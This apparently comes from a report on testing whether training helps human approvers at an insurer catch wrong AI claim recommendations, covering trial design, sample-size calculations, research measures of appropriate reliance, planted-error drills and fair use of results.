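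The insurer does not have to leave anyone untrained for long. It can draw lots and start half of the team later:

| Week | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test, then course | Test |
| 4 | Test | Test, then course |
| 12 | Test | Test |
| 24 | Test | Test |

Both groups get the same cases in the same week. Suppose the first group's catch rate rises from 50% to 62% by week 4, while the second group's falls from 50% to 42% because the new cases are harder. A before-and-after comparison would put the course's effect at 12 points, but the better estimate is the 20-point gap between the groups in week 4.

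Feedback can bias the results of this design. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) argues that employees' past clicks and the feedback they received affect how they respond to the next fake email, so a simple trend cannot show whether training works. A message that reveals a planted error also teaches staff a little, so the insurer should hold these messages back until both groups have finished a test, or at least send them to both groups equally.

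The second group could also get a one-line reminder to check the file. Ho and colleagues describe a phishing study in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only been emailed warnings about failing future tests. If the reminder works as well as the course, the insurer doesn't need to pay for the course.

The later tests matter because gains fade. Ho and colleagues review earlier research in which security quiz scores had returned to their starting level after four or five months. In one study, the benefit was gone within a month.

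Some test cases should contain a type of error that the course did not cover. If the course covered misread documents, wrong policy terms and unflagged invoices, the test might include a recommendation based on another customer's file. The insurer should report the results for these cases separately. If approvers improve only on the three types they practised, the course has taught them a useful list of errors to look for, but it will need a new lesson whenever the system starts to fail in a new way.

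### How many wrong outputs the test needs

Chance can easily produce a difference between two small groups. The usual standard has two parts. If the course makes no difference, the test should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time (the significance level). If the course really raises the catch rate from 50% to 70%, the test should detect this 80% of the time (its power). The number of wrong outputs that each group must judge is then

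n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and 0.6 is the average of the two catch rates. By the same formula, detecting course A's jump in false rejections from 5% to 25% takes about 49 correct outputs per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, which would mean 19 more false rejections a week, takes about 2,200 per group.

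The figure of 93 assumes that every judgement is independent, as if 93 different people had each judged one wrong output. When each person judges several, the results tell the insurer less, because a careful approver will catch most of them and a careless one will miss most. The requirement grows to

93 × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of wrong outputs per person and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.1 and each approver judges five wrong outputs, each group needs about 130 of them, and so 26 approvers. If each judges 19, it needs about 260, and 14 approvers.

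The insurer has only ten approvers, five per group. With an r of 0.1, each group's results can never give more information than 5 / 0.1 = 50 independent judgements, however many cases the approvers judge. The insurer therefore cannot reliably detect a 20-point rise just by comparing the two groups after the course.

It can do better by comparing how much each approver changed, as in the staggered design, because that removes differences between people that stay the same over time. It can also repeat the test with the next intake and combine the results.

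Waiting for natural errors would take even longer. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, experts would have to reassess 1,860 claims to find 93 wrong recommendations. At twelve minutes per claim, that would take 372 hours for one group.

### What a small firm can find out

A firm with two approvers cannot run a convincing trial. If they catch 12 of 24 wrong outputs before a course and 17 of 24 afterwards, the measured rise is 21 percentage points. Allowing only for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 48.

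The firm can still test whether its approvers catch enough errors now, which is the more pressing question for most decisions. The test takes an afternoon. If the approvers catch only 4 of 24 errors, their true catch rate is unlikely to be above about 36%, and the owner knows not to rely on them as a safeguard. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this kind of test a "reliance drill" in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and argue that it should be a standard part of risk management.

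Small firms can also test only for large effects, since detecting a rise from 50% to 90% takes about 20 wrong outputs per group before any adjustment for repeated judgements. A trade association could give the same cases to 30 firms and pool the results. With so few approvers, the owner can also read every reason they wrote, and may learn more from those than from the percentages.

### How researchers measure reliance, and where they disagree

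Researchers call it "appropriate reliance" when people accept AI advice that is right and reject AI advice that is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found no agreed method. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance separately, but only eight reported under-reliance. Course A would look good in an experiment that measured only over-reliance.

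Accuracy would be a misleading measure for the insurer in a different way. Its approvers judge 92.8% of recommendations correctly before training and 93.8% after course B, so an excellent course appears to have had almost no effect. Both scores are below the 95% that an approver would get by accepting every recommendation unread.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies add the rates of the two kinds of mistake together. Before training, approvers miss 50% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of right ones, a total of 55%. After course A, they miss 30% and reject 25%, which is also 55%, so the total doesn't show the 190 extra rejections of right outputs.

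Trust ratings are a worse measure of whether the training worked. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Researchers disagree more deeply about which cases should count. In about half of the experiments, they take the traditional approach and count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The main alternative is to have people decide before they see the advice, then count only the cases where their decision and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the two measures used in this alternative. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and relative AI reliance is how often they give up a wrong answer when the AI is right.

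Suppose approvers write down a provisional decision on 50 claims where the system is wrong. They are right on 40 and make the system's mistake on the other 10. After seeing the recommendations, they keep 30 of their 40 right decisions. Their relative self-reliance is 75% (30 of 40), but their catch rate is 60% (30 of 50) because it includes the 10 shared mistakes.

An employer should judge the course by the catch rate, because a claimant who is wrongly refused loses the money whether or not the AI led the approver astray. Supporters of the newer approach are right that an approver who would have refused the claim anyway was not led astray, and Hunter and colleagues likewise call people over-reliant only if they would have decided better alone. The newer measure helps to explain the result. In this example, half of the 20 missed errors call for better knowledge of claims, and the other half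 for practice in standing by a sound decision.

The newer approach also has a practical drawback. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people to decide before they saw the advice. Deciding first may change how people check the advice, so the experiments' results may not hold for approvers who see it immediately.

The choice of cases can also make numbers from different studies impossible to compare. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and fake videos. When people and AI disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4, which isn't comparable with the insurer's 1.64 because it leaves out all the easy cases on which people and AI agreed from the start.

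*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a way to connect these measures to money. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker and splits their losses into two parts. One part comes from relying on AI too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to tell when the AI's judgment is better than their own. An employer may be able to reduce the first part with an instruction, but reducing the second takes better training, better evidence or a different process.

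Nearly all of this research has two limits. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and most of the measures assume that a person either accepts or rejects a single piece of advice. A clerk who rewrites half of an LLM's letter does neither, and researchers have barely begun to measure this kind of partial use.

### When to retrain

The insurer should repeat the test after each significant update to the AI system, because the system may now make different errors. If approvers still catch the old types but miss a new one, they need only a short lesson on that type. The insurer should also test when it adds new products or staff.

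Between updates, planted errors can alert a manager to a drop in the catch rate. If ten approvers each get one a week, they see 40 in four weeks, and a team with a catch rate of 70% should catch about 28. The count will often fall anywhere from 22 to 34 by chance, so a manager should not order a refresher just because it fell from 30 to 25, but should look into a count of 18.

The false rejection rate helps to show why the catch rate has fallen. Suppose the catch rate falls from 70% to 50% while false rejections fall from 5% to 1.5%. The team's d′ is still about 2.17, so the approvers can tell wrong outputs from right ones as well as before, but they have become more willing to accept outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same pattern in factories, where inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their cut-off has changed. Shorter sessions or more planted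 errors might correct such a change, but another lesson on scanned reports would not. If the catch rate falls while false rejections stay at 5%, the approvers have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and a lesson is more likely to help.

If training doesn't improve discrimination, the insurer should change the process. Berger and colleagues tested one alternative, in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. If the insurer's handlers are right on 80% of claims and make their mistakes independently, this process would catch 64% of wrong recommendations and reject 4% of right ones, which is nearly as good as course B, without any training. But at twelve minutes per decision, it would take about 246 hours a week, compared with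 50 for three-minute checks.

### Using the results without punishing people

Individual scores are too noisy to use as grounds for discipline. An approver who catches 70% of errors and sees four planted errors a month will miss at least two of them in about one month out of three. In a team of ten such approvers, three or four would look careless in a typical month, and it would usually be a different group each time.

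Ho and colleagues found much the same with phishing. Avoiding one fake email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. More than half of employees clicked on at least one during the eight months, so a company that disciplined everyone who failed a test would eventually discipline most of its staff.

Managers should see results for the team, broken down by type of error, time of day and workload. Individual results can go to the approver and the trainer, who can use them to choose the next practice cases. If an approver's catch rate stays low for many months, the trainer should first find out whether that person has a harder queue or less time per claim.

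The team's results can also count against managers. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. If the whole team catches 30% of errors at ninety seconds per claim and 65% at three minutes, the person who set the ninety-second limit is the most accountable for the missed errors.
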